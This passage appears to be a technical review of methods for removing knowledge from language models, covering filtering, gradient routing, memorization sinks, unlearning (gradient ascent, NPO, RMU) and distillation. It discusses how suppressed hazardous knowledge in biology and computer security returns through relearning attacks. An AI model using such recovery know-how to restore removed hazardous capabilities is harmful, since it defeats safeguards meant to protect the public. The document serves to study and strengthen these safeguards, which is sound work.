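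Filtering has worked less well elsewhere. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it was ineffective in tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly. They read the evidence as showing that filtering can remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Developers often don't publish how much they filtered, so it's hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

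Filtering errors are a particular problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents only if more than half of what it flags is harmless. The 2% it misses may not matter for a skill that takes thousands of documents to learn, but a single missed document can contain an entire password. An exact search is a better filter for a known password, but no such search exists for a subject like virology.

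### Sending unwanted knowledge to weights that can be deleted

If a filter is bound to miss some of the unwanted documents, a developer can train on all of them but try to control which weights store the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking or weakening certain gradients, so that examples labelled as unwanted mostly change a chosen set of weights. The developer deletes those weights after training.

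A model with two weights shows why this method might also work on unwanted examples that nobody labelled. Suppose the model's output is k + f, where k will be kept and f will be deleted, and the secret is that the output should be 8. Both weights start at 0. Training on a labelled copy of the secret changes only f, which rises to 8. If the model then trains on an unlabelled copy, its output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and k stays at 0. Deleting f therefore removes the whole secret. With filtering, the model would have skipped the labelled copy and learned the secret from the unlabelled one.

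Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it depends on the order of training. If the unlabelled copy came first, both weights would rise to 4, and deleting f would leave half the secret behind.

Absorption can also extend to related material. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's internal state. After training, the other words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

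To test removal, researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories. The forget set consisted of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. The researchers added extra neurons to some layers and directed learning from selected words in the labelled forget stories towards those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons, then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on other stories.

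When every story the model was meant to forget had a label, filtering made the model most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of the stories it was meant to forget. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed.

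Cloud and colleagues ran a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, but the result is less impressive than it first looks. They routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions of general text even more than its predictions of virology text, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of general fine-tuning. After they retrained it on two virology examples, its loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on general text was 0.032 higher.

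After the removal, the model typically assigned about 17% less probability to each token of virology text and about 3% less to each token of general text. The removal did target virology, and this result held when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation. But the model must still have a good deal of knowledge about virology to predict virology text this well.

### Does routing beat filtering when labels are wrong?

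Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Examples labelled as unwanted can update only the weights marked for deletion. For examples labelled as safe, the program switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the marked weights to zero.

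They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-weight model trained on English and Spanish stories. In each block of the network, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. They then withheld the labels from part of the Spanish text and measured how much Spanish leaked into the weights to be kept. The measure was the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish as well as those weights did.

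When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering leaks 100% by this measure, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging because Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow, which means larger models need more accurate filters.

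The leakage of 0.7% is an average over a whole language, so it should not be applied to a single secret. Almost a million tokens' worth of Spanish still leaked, and the measurement does not show whether a particular sentence was part of it. Selective gradient masking comes with no proof that would determine this.

The second experiment was more realistic, because the labels came from Wikipedia's own article classifier and the labelling errors were natural. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

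At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also learned more from the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, whose training data excluded them. The method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. The masked model and the strictly filtered one both needed 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 50. (The next section takes up such methods.)

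The difference between masking and RMU is large, but the comparison with filtering is harder to interpret because part of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that had been trained less and had similar general ability, the two behaved alike in the later stages of relearning. The results suggest that masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering and offered a better trade-off between removing knowledge and keeping general ability.

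Both experiments used small models and measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology made up almost 4% of the Wikipedia data, probably far more than the share of hazardous text in a normal training set. If the results hold for larger models, a developer could train one model, give the complete version to trusted users such as medical researchers, and give everyone else a version without the marked weights.

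### What the remaining weights still show

Deleting the weights that learned a secret can leave a model different from one trained without the secret. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) proves this for a simple linear network trained with a form of gradient routing. The deleted weights contributed to the network's predictions during training, so they affected the errors from which all the other weights learned.

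This can happen in the model with output k + f. Suppose training on the secret has set f to 8. The next example is an ordinary one that uses the same two weights, and its correct output is 5. Only k may change, so training moves it to −3, since −3 + 8 = 5. If the developer then deletes f, the model outputs −3, whereas a model that had never trained on the secret would have k = 5 and output 5.

The model is now worse at its ordinary task, and the deleted information can still be recovered from it. Anyone who knows that the correct output is 5 and sees that k is −3 can work out that the deleted weight was 8. Real networks are far less transparent, but the example shows that routing can't guarantee complete forgetting even if it sends every labelled update to the right place.

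Selective gradient masking reduces this problem by switching off the marked weights for examples labelled as safe. In the example above, k would then learn to produce 5 by itself. But unlabelled examples still run through the whole network, and they made up three-quarters of the English text in the first experiment and nine-tenths of the non-biology text in the second.

Ghosal and colleagues also saw the problem in practice when they trained a language model on short stories, some repeated many times, and routed the updates from the repeated stories to separate neurons. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before they deleted those neurons, and deleting them did more harm the longer the model had been trained.

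This looks less favourable than Shilov and colleagues' results, but the tasks were different. The repeated stories were of the same kind as the others, so keeping them from the general neurons deprived those neurons of useful training data. Spanish is less useful for predicting English. Ghosal and colleagues also never switched off the separate neurons during training.

### Giving each text its own neurons

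Memorization Sinks, the method that Ghosal and colleagues propose instead, lets every text train the general neurons but gives memorisation a more stable place to build up. In their main experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are active for all texts, and the remaining 30% are the sinks. Each text has an identification number that activates about a third of the sinks, and the same ones are activated whenever the text is repeated. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

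The method relies on a pattern that Toneva and colleagues observed earlier, in which networks repeatedly learn and forget the same examples. Training on the next few stories tends to overwrite what a general neuron learned about one story, while it reinforces what helps with all stories. A sink is switched off for most other texts, so it keeps more of what it learned. When the story appears again, the sinks already predict much of it, so the general neurons have less to learn. The general neurons also can't come to depend on any given sink, because it is usually off.

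Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 100 stories repeated 128 times each, mixed with 20,000 stories that appeared once. An ordinary model learned the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. After the sinks were deleted, the new model's loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. On unseen stories, it performed about as well as the ordinary model and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

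In larger tests, on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. The method still worked when up to 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but it worked much less well when half were wrong.

These results are good if the goal is to reduce word-for-word copying, but they fall well short of complete forgetting. Suppose a model that never memorised a story has a loss of 1.5 nats per token. A model with 66% of that loss has an advantage of about 0.5 nats per token, or around 100 nats over a 200-token story, which is far more than anyone would need to tell that the story had been in its training data. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method against attempts to extract the memorised text.

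### Why random strings come out more cleanly than prose

Before designing the sinks, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether an engineer could find and delete memorised text in an ordinary model. They trained one model on the 100 repeated stories and another on repeated copies of 100 stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then used two methods to identify the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off.

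Pruning worked poorly on both random strings and natural stories. Integrated gradients, which scores each neuron by how much it contributes to a prediction, removed the random strings effectively with little harm to the model's general ability, but was much less successful with the natural stories. With both methods, removing natural stories did more damage to the rest of the model than removing random strings.

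Their proposed explanation is that memory of natural text becomes entangled with general language ability. A story about a dog in a park uses ordinary grammar and common sequences of events, which the model already represents. Training can memorise the story by slightly adjusting those representations, but removing the adjustments disturbs everything else that uses the same representations.

They prove that training reaches this solution in a simple two-layer linear network, where gradient descent from a suitable starting point finds the weights with the smallest total square. Suppose that memorising a story requires changing an output by 6. Making the whole change through one private feature that only this story has adds 6² = 36 to the total. Spreading the change equally over that feature and four features shared with other stories changes each weight by 1.2, which adds only 5 × 1.2² = 7.2.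 Training therefore spreads the change, and most of the memory ends up in shared features even though the private feature could have held all of it.

The proof covers natural text in a very simple network and doesn't show how a transformer stores random strings. But a random string has little in common with other text, so there are fewer shared features to adjust. This probably explains why random strings were easier to remove. Nguyen and colleagues' transformer also kept its random strings largely separate from the reusable skill it had learned.

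A model has no other use for a random code, and these experiments suggest that it may also store the code more separately, so that an engineer can remove it without breaking something else. A novel or a news article is harder to remove because the model has other uses for what it learns from the text and may store it less separately. A developer who may later have to remove such a text can do so much more reliably by confining it to a shard during training than by searching for it in the finished model.

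Even for random strings, the evidence is only about outputs. Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons and measured how badly the model then predicted the strings. They did not compare how fast it relearned the strings with how fast a new model would learn them. Their main experiments with sinks used natural stories, so it is also unknown whether sinks would hold random strings any better. An engineer who wants to remove a password has good reason to expect that deleting a few neurons would stop the model from producing it, but would still need a relearning test to check the remaining weights for traces.

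## Do unlearning methods remove information from language models or hide it?

The best-known unlearning methods mostly hide what a language model learned in pretraining, its long first phase of training on general text. The model stops giving the answers, but a little more training brings most of them back. The evidence is more mixed for facts that researchers taught a model shortly before trying to remove them. When those facts are random, unlearning may sometimes remove them rather than hide them.

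These methods start from a trained model that was not prepared in advance for having information removed. The developer picks a quantity that should change if the model forgot the material, such as the probability it gives to an answer, and trains the model until that quantity changes. Different changes to the weights can produce the same result, and some leave the knowledge in place.

### Three ways to make a model stop answering

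Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. A language model gives every text x a probability π(x), and ordinary training raises the probability of the training texts. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

loss = average of log π(x) over the forget set.

This loss has no minimum, because a logarithm can fall without limit. The updates also get stronger as the answer becomes less likely. When the answer has probability p, the gradient on its score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about 50 times larger at 1% than at 98%. Long runs therefore tend to ruin the whole model. A common variant, gradient difference, limits the damage by training normally on retained text at the same time.

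Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the current probability with π₀(x), the probability before unlearning began:

loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x))).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the brake. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes each text in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

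2π(x)^β / (π(x)^β + π₀(x)^β).

This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.002 once it is a thousandth as likely. NPO is therefore less destructive, but its loss still depends only on the model's outputs.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activations instead. The developer chooses a layer and a random direction u, then trains the model to minimise

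loss = average over the forget set of the sum over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the layer's activation at token t and c sets the length of the target. A second term keeps the activations on retained text close to what they were. When the model reads about a forbidden subject, its later layers now receive a meaningless signal. But the model can achieve this by recognising the subject and overwriting the signal, without deleting what its other weights hold about it.

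A toy model shows how a model can stop giving an answer that it still stores. Suppose the model has learned the answers to 100 questions with two options each. For question *i* it computes the score g × mᵢ, where the memory mᵢ is +4 if the first option is right and −4 if the second is. All the questions share the gate g, which starts at 1, so the model initially gives the right option a probability of 98%.

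Gradient ascent on all 100 questions changes the gate far more than the memories, because every question pushes the gate in the same direction while only one question pushes each memory. When the gate reaches 0, the model gives each option a 50% probability, but each memory has only shrunk from 4 to about 3.999. If the ascent continues, the gate turns negative and the model gives the wrong options high probabilities, so anyone can get the right answers by choosing the other option each time.

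Suppose somebody trains this model on 80 of the questions. The gate returns to about 1, and the model also answers the other 20 correctly without being retrained on them. In a model that had never learned those 20, the memories would be 0. Multiplying them by any gate still gives 0, so that model would keep guessing.

### A test that does not reteach the answers

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this principle. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the unlearned ones, then

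I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This applies the indistinguishability standard to a single answer. Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a large network, so the test looks for signs that it isn't zero.

In Deeb and Roger's test, the tester collects facts that do not reveal one another, makes the model unlearn all of them, and splits them at random into two groups. The tester then retrains the model on one group and asks about the other. If the model answers the second group well, that knowledge must still have been in its weights after unlearning. Earlier relearning tests, such as Golatkar and colleagues' retraining on forgotten faces, used the forgotten material itself, so the tester had to decide how fast relearning must be to show that the model had retained the information. Deeb and Roger's test avoids that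 problem, but it needs many independent facts, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming.

They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion weights. Three of their collections covered knowledge the model had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and questions on biology and computer security from WMDP, the source of the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used. They removed WMDP questions that overlapped or tested skills, which left 785. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing facts in only one format.

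The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on all the wrong answers to each question. All three lowered accuracy on the unlearned facts, although training on wrong answers worked less well. Retraining then restored accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

That percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 68% of four-option questions right. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 60%. Guessing would give 25%, so about four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing has returned, which is still far from removal.

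Retraining recovered much of the model's knowledge of the years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. This suggests that the methods did not fail only because Deeb and Roger had limited the loss of accuracy on that material to 5% in their other tests.

Deeb and Roger did not test NPO, but Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did in a similar experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They asked a language model open-ended questions from WMDP and had GPT-4 score the answers. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with NPO lowered this to 1, and retraining on harmless public text that did not contain the answers raised it to 5.08. Gradient ascent and gradient difference gave similar results, with both returning to 5.2 after retraining. This experiment is less conclusive than Deeb and Roger's because text on a related subject can help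 a model produce relevant-sounding answers, but it gives no reason to think that NPO's brake makes it better at removing knowledge.

### The random birthdays

Deeb and Roger's fourth collection paired randomly generated names with randomly generated birth years. No model could know these pairs in advance, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on them and then tried to make it unlearn them. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered the birth years as well. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. They replaced the duplicates and ran the experiment again.

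With the corrected data, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also ran the retraining on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it answered at most 31.2% of the questions correctly. If the original model scored close to 100%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, which is close to the result for these two methods. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, so the birthdays were not easy for every method to remove.

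Another experiment checked whether the test could find hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held them. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the birthdays they meant to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore find random facts that are still in the model, at least when they are hidden in this way.

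Unlike the facts in the other collections, the birthdays were random and the model had learned them by fine-tuning. Either difference could explain why they were easier to remove. Ghosal and colleagues' experiments suggest that randomness matters, since switching off a few neurons removed random strings more cleanly than stories. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning was the main reason, because it may make only superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The years of historical events support this. Knowing one exact year hardly helps to predict another, so those facts are nearly as independent as the birthdays, yet they came back. Mixing random birthdays into a model's pretraining text would help to separate the two explanations.

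The birthday result is encouraging for someone who wants a password removed from a model that learned it during recent fine-tuning. If the password was in the original training data, it may be harder to remove, as the historical years were.

TOFU, a common benchmark for unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs on 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on these pairs, then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can easily tell how a model without the data would answer. But a method that works on these pairs may fail on knowledge from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger recommend testing on that as well.

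Unlearning doesn't always remove freshly taught facts, however. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn facts about the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then retrained the model on related text that left out certain book titles. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time, but this rate fell with further unlearning. The same method can therefore look weak or strong on a benchmark of freshly taught facts, depending on when the researchers stop unlearning.

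### Why the order of training matters

Path dependence, described earlier for ordinary training, also affects unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient ascent can make two models diverge if they learned the same data in different orders.

A model with one weight shows the effect. The target for the weight is 4 on dataset A and 6 on dataset B, and each stage of training moves the weight halfway from its current value to the target. Starting from 0, training on A and then B moves the weight to 2 and then 4, while training on B and then A moves it to 3 and then 3.5.

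A developer now wants both models to forget B. The reference model, retrained only on A, has a weight of 2. Each step of gradient ascent increases a weight's distance from 6 by a tenth. The first model passes 2 after about seven steps, and the second after about five. Someone who has only the forget set can't tell when to stop, because the right number of steps depends on A and on the order of training. If the developer continues for 50 steps, the gap between the two weights grows from 0.5 to about 59, and both models become useless.

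The general proof covers linear regression with more weights than training examples, where each stage of training also penalises movement away from the previous weights. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and X holds the k inputs in the forget set. Multiplying by I + M stretches the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set and leaves the rest alone. Yu and colleagues show that, after some number of steps, the average squared difference between the models' predictions on new data is at least

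C × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ,

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the two models. The models eventually differ so much that they can't both be close to the same reference. This is the opposite of what makes the proofs of forgetting in an earlier section work, since those rely on steps that bring different models together.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, such as gradient difference. It describes what happens if unlearning goes on long enough, but developers normally stop before the model collapses. Yu and colleagues therefore tested gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO (a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the starting model) on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

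The researchers fine-tuned each model on instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, which differed only in whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals, which they had chosen only as material for studying training order. The four versions soon behaved differently. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

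Training order also affected how widely a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and unlearned one. Only that wording became less likely with four of the six training orders they tried, while both became less likely with the other two.

Most of the models were also slowest to unlearn the refusals when they had learned them last. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 7.9 when the model had learned them first and by 0.18 when it had learned them last. The paper mentions one exception to this "recency effect", but its results contain two among 15 combinations of model and method, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. The researchers' online summary, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Princeton Language and Intelligence), leaves the cause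 for further study.

This seems to conflict with the birthday result, in which unlearning removed recently taught facts best, but the two experiments measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured how fast an answer became less likely during unlearning, and did not test whether retraining would restore it. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts first, then measured how much came back. How quickly a model stops giving an answer may not indicate whether it has lost that answer for good.

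"Recent" also means different things in the two papers. Deeb and Roger compared fine-tuning with pretraining, while Yu and colleagues reordered only fine-tuning stages. The material differed too, since thousands of refusals that all begin with the same apology teach a general habit, while each birthday is a separate fact. Seeing how the two results fit together would require teaching a model random facts at different stages, unlearning them all equally thoroughly, and then trying to recover them.

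### Forgotten pictures that return by themselves

In Deeb and Roger's test, the model retrains on some of the unlearned facts. But Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025) that image classifiers can recover forgotten examples without seeing any of them again.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Ordinary pictures would have revealed little, since even a reference network retrained without them gets nearly all of them right. Such a network got slightly under half of the unusual ones right.

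Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on these pictures down to about 50%, close to the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each network a little more on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, while the reference's accuracy stayed the same, so the networks can't have learned to recognise the forgotten pictures from the retained ones. The recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers used new pictures instead, so using pictures the network had already been trained on helped.

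Hidden information is a serious problem in practice because it can resurface without an attacker. A company might unlearn some data, check that the model no longer outputs it, and then accidentally bring it back with a routine update.

Siddiqui and colleagues could partly predict which methods would fail from how far unlearning had moved the weights. The networks that recovered most had moved only a short distance. This may be because hiding memories can take a much smaller change to the weights than erasing them. In the toy model with a gate, closing the gate moves the weights by a distance of about 1, while erasing all 100 memories, each of size 4, would move them by √(100 × 4²) = 40.

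They therefore tried methods that move the weights further. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on retained data, which resembles noisy fine-tuning but lacks its proof. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted recovery much better than existing methods, but the methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

The distance that unlearning moves a model's weights is a useful warning sign, but a large distance doesn't show that information is gone. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes.

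### Why relearning works so well

Two papers from 2026 offer related explanations for language models. In both, unlearning mostly changes something that many facts share, like the gate in the toy model, so retraining on a few facts can change it back for all of them.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that one thing the facts share is their wording. They taught a model about the fictional authors in TOFU, made it unlearn ten of them, and asked for the authors' full names. The answers all followed a template like "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is...". As unlearning continued, it suppressed the template's words more than the names. If the model can't begin the sentence, it never reaches the name, so the name seems to be gone.

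The researchers then retrained the model on one of two sets of text. The first contained other questions about the same authors and could mention their names. The second contained questions asking for the names of different authors, in the same format as the unlearned questions. The second set restored more of the missing names with all three unlearning methods they tried. In one case, it restored names after a few updates, while the first set restored none.

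Yoon and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments that had suggested retraining restores unlearned knowledge best when the text is on a related subject. When they used the same number of training steps for every set of text, most of that advantage disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, retraining on meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as retraining on text about Harry Potter.

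To fix this, they paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning them. Unlearning then has no single template to suppress, so it has to lower the probability of the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning with paraphrased questions, retraining in the old format no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. These tests checked only whether the full name appeared in the model's output, so they can't show that the weights no longer hold it.

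In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that the facts share in a language model's activations. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were more likely to last.

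Their simplified analysis gives a formula for this. If σₖ² is the variance along direction k, then after T steps of retraining

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2%.

Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the other directions. They combined MCU with existing methods and used Deeb and Roger's test. The existing methods include MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers to give outputs at right angles to their original ones, and CIR, which removes the dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on the computer-security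 questions, 57.6% of which the original model answered correctly.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU made little difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU reduced recovery further. With all three techniques together, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. That model ended at 26.4% on the biology questions and 30.9% on the years.

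These final scores are low enough to be compatible with removal, since guessing gives 25% and the model that had never seen Deeb and Roger's birthdays reached 31.2% after retraining. But the scores are also compatible with better hiding. Xiao and colleagues chose the minor directions because retraining rarely reverses changes along them, and a change that is hard to reverse can still leave the information in the model. Their experiments focus on retraining, and they name jailbreaks and reduced numerical precision as other possible ways to recover the knowledge.

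Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. With a more thorough search for training settings, they got the same accuracy as from an unprotected model, which is a reason for caution about claims that a method resists fine-tuning.

### When a test recovers nothing

Information may still be in the weights even when a relearning test recovers nothing, and the toy model shows how Deeb and Roger's test could miss it. Suppose each of the 100 questions has its own gate, and unlearning closes them all. Retraining on 80 questions opens their gates, but the other 20 stay shut with their memories intact. The model then does no better on those 20 questions than one that never learned the answers, so the test would wrongly indicate that the information was removed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this possibility. Their experiment with birthdays hidden in half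 of the layers was partly an attempt to produce such selective hiding. Retraining still recovered the birthdays, but the experiment tested only one way of hiding facts.

The test also averages over many facts. With 157 held-out questions and two runs, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a few surviving facts could easily go unnoticed. That may not matter much if the goal is to make a model bad at a subject, but one surviving password can be a serious leak. Someone who wants to remove a single password also has no other facts to retrain on. They could plant similar random codes beside it before training and unlearn them together, but that requires planning ahead, and the model might still treat the real password differently.

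A method that has withstood many different attacks deserves more trust than one that has withstood a single attack, but testing alone can't prove that the information is gone. If someone encrypted a password and wrote the result into the last few digits of a model's weights, no efficient test could tell those digits from random noise without the key, yet anyone with the key could read the password immediately. Ordinary training is very unlikely to do this, but the example shows why proof of absence has to come from how the weights were produced, as with retraining from scratch or a certified procedure.

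## Does training a fresh network on an old one's outputs leave unwanted information behind?

A new network trained on an old one's outputs mostly avoids inheriting unwanted information, provided that it starts from random weights and those outputs no longer reveal the information. This kind of training is called distillation, and companies mainly use it to make smaller, cheaper models. One network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The unlearning methods in the previous section stopped models from giving answers that their weights still held. Distillation can avoid this problem because a student that starts from random weights never receives the teacher's weights.

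### What can reach the student

In distillation, a language model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just to predict the actual next token. The usual loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose that the student's starting weights and the training texts have nothing to do with a secret Y. The student can then learn about Y only from the teacher's outputs on those texts, so

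I(student's weights; Y) ≤ I(teacher's outputs; Y),

where I is the mutual information that Deeb and Roger used to define removal. If the outputs reveal nothing about the secret, the student's weights hold nothing about it either, and no later attack can recover it.

It is hard to be sure that the old network's outputs reveal no unwanted information. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens outputs 50,000 probabilities at every position in a text. At 16 bits each, the probabilities at a single position can hold 800,000 bits, and an 8-digit code takes only 26.6.

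The toy model from the previous section, in which one gate multiplies 100 stored answers, shows how a leak could happen. If unlearning closes the gate completely, a fresh student learns none of the answers. If the gate stops at 0.05, the teacher gives each right option a probability of about 55%. That is close to guessing, but a student that matches the teacher closely will still learn which option is right for all 100 questions. If unlearning pushes the gate below zero, the student learns every answer in reverse.

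### Copying an ideal teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much the student's starting weights matter. They first trained two kinds of language model from scratch. One had about 100 million weights and trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They aimed to remove its Korean. The other had about 300 million weights and trained on ordinary English text and arithmetic problems. They aimed to remove its multiplication and division but keep its addition and subtraction.

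For each task they also trained an ideal model, which never saw the unwanted material. They trained two students to match the ideal model's outputs on all the texts, including the unwanted ones. One student started from the original model, which had the unwanted ability, and the other started from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the ideal model fell close to zero, so the two students behaved almost identically.

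The researchers then trained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, using ten learning rates and recording the best result at each step, as a determined attacker would. The student that started from the original model regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the other two models. The student that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same speed as the ideal model. Even the ideal model got about half of the multiplication and division problems right by the end, so the students' results should be judged against that model's.

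Both students had the same teacher and the same texts, and they ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. Unlearning methods that train a model's outputs are designed to reach the first student's state and usually fall well short of it, but this experiment shows that even reaching it would not remove the ability.

But the experiment can't show exactly what survived in the first student. A network that has learned Korean will have useful representations of Korean characters and word endings as well as particular facts, and any of these would speed up relearning. Unlike Zhou's experiment with invented facts, this one has no control for general practice.

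### Distilling a suppressed model

Developers who want to remove something usually don't have an ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability in the original model and distilled the result into a student with random weights. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability when it reads unwanted text. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, about what a model would get by guessing uniformly from its vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

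In every case, the distilled student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the suppressed model it had copied, and some students relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the suppression had gone badly. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

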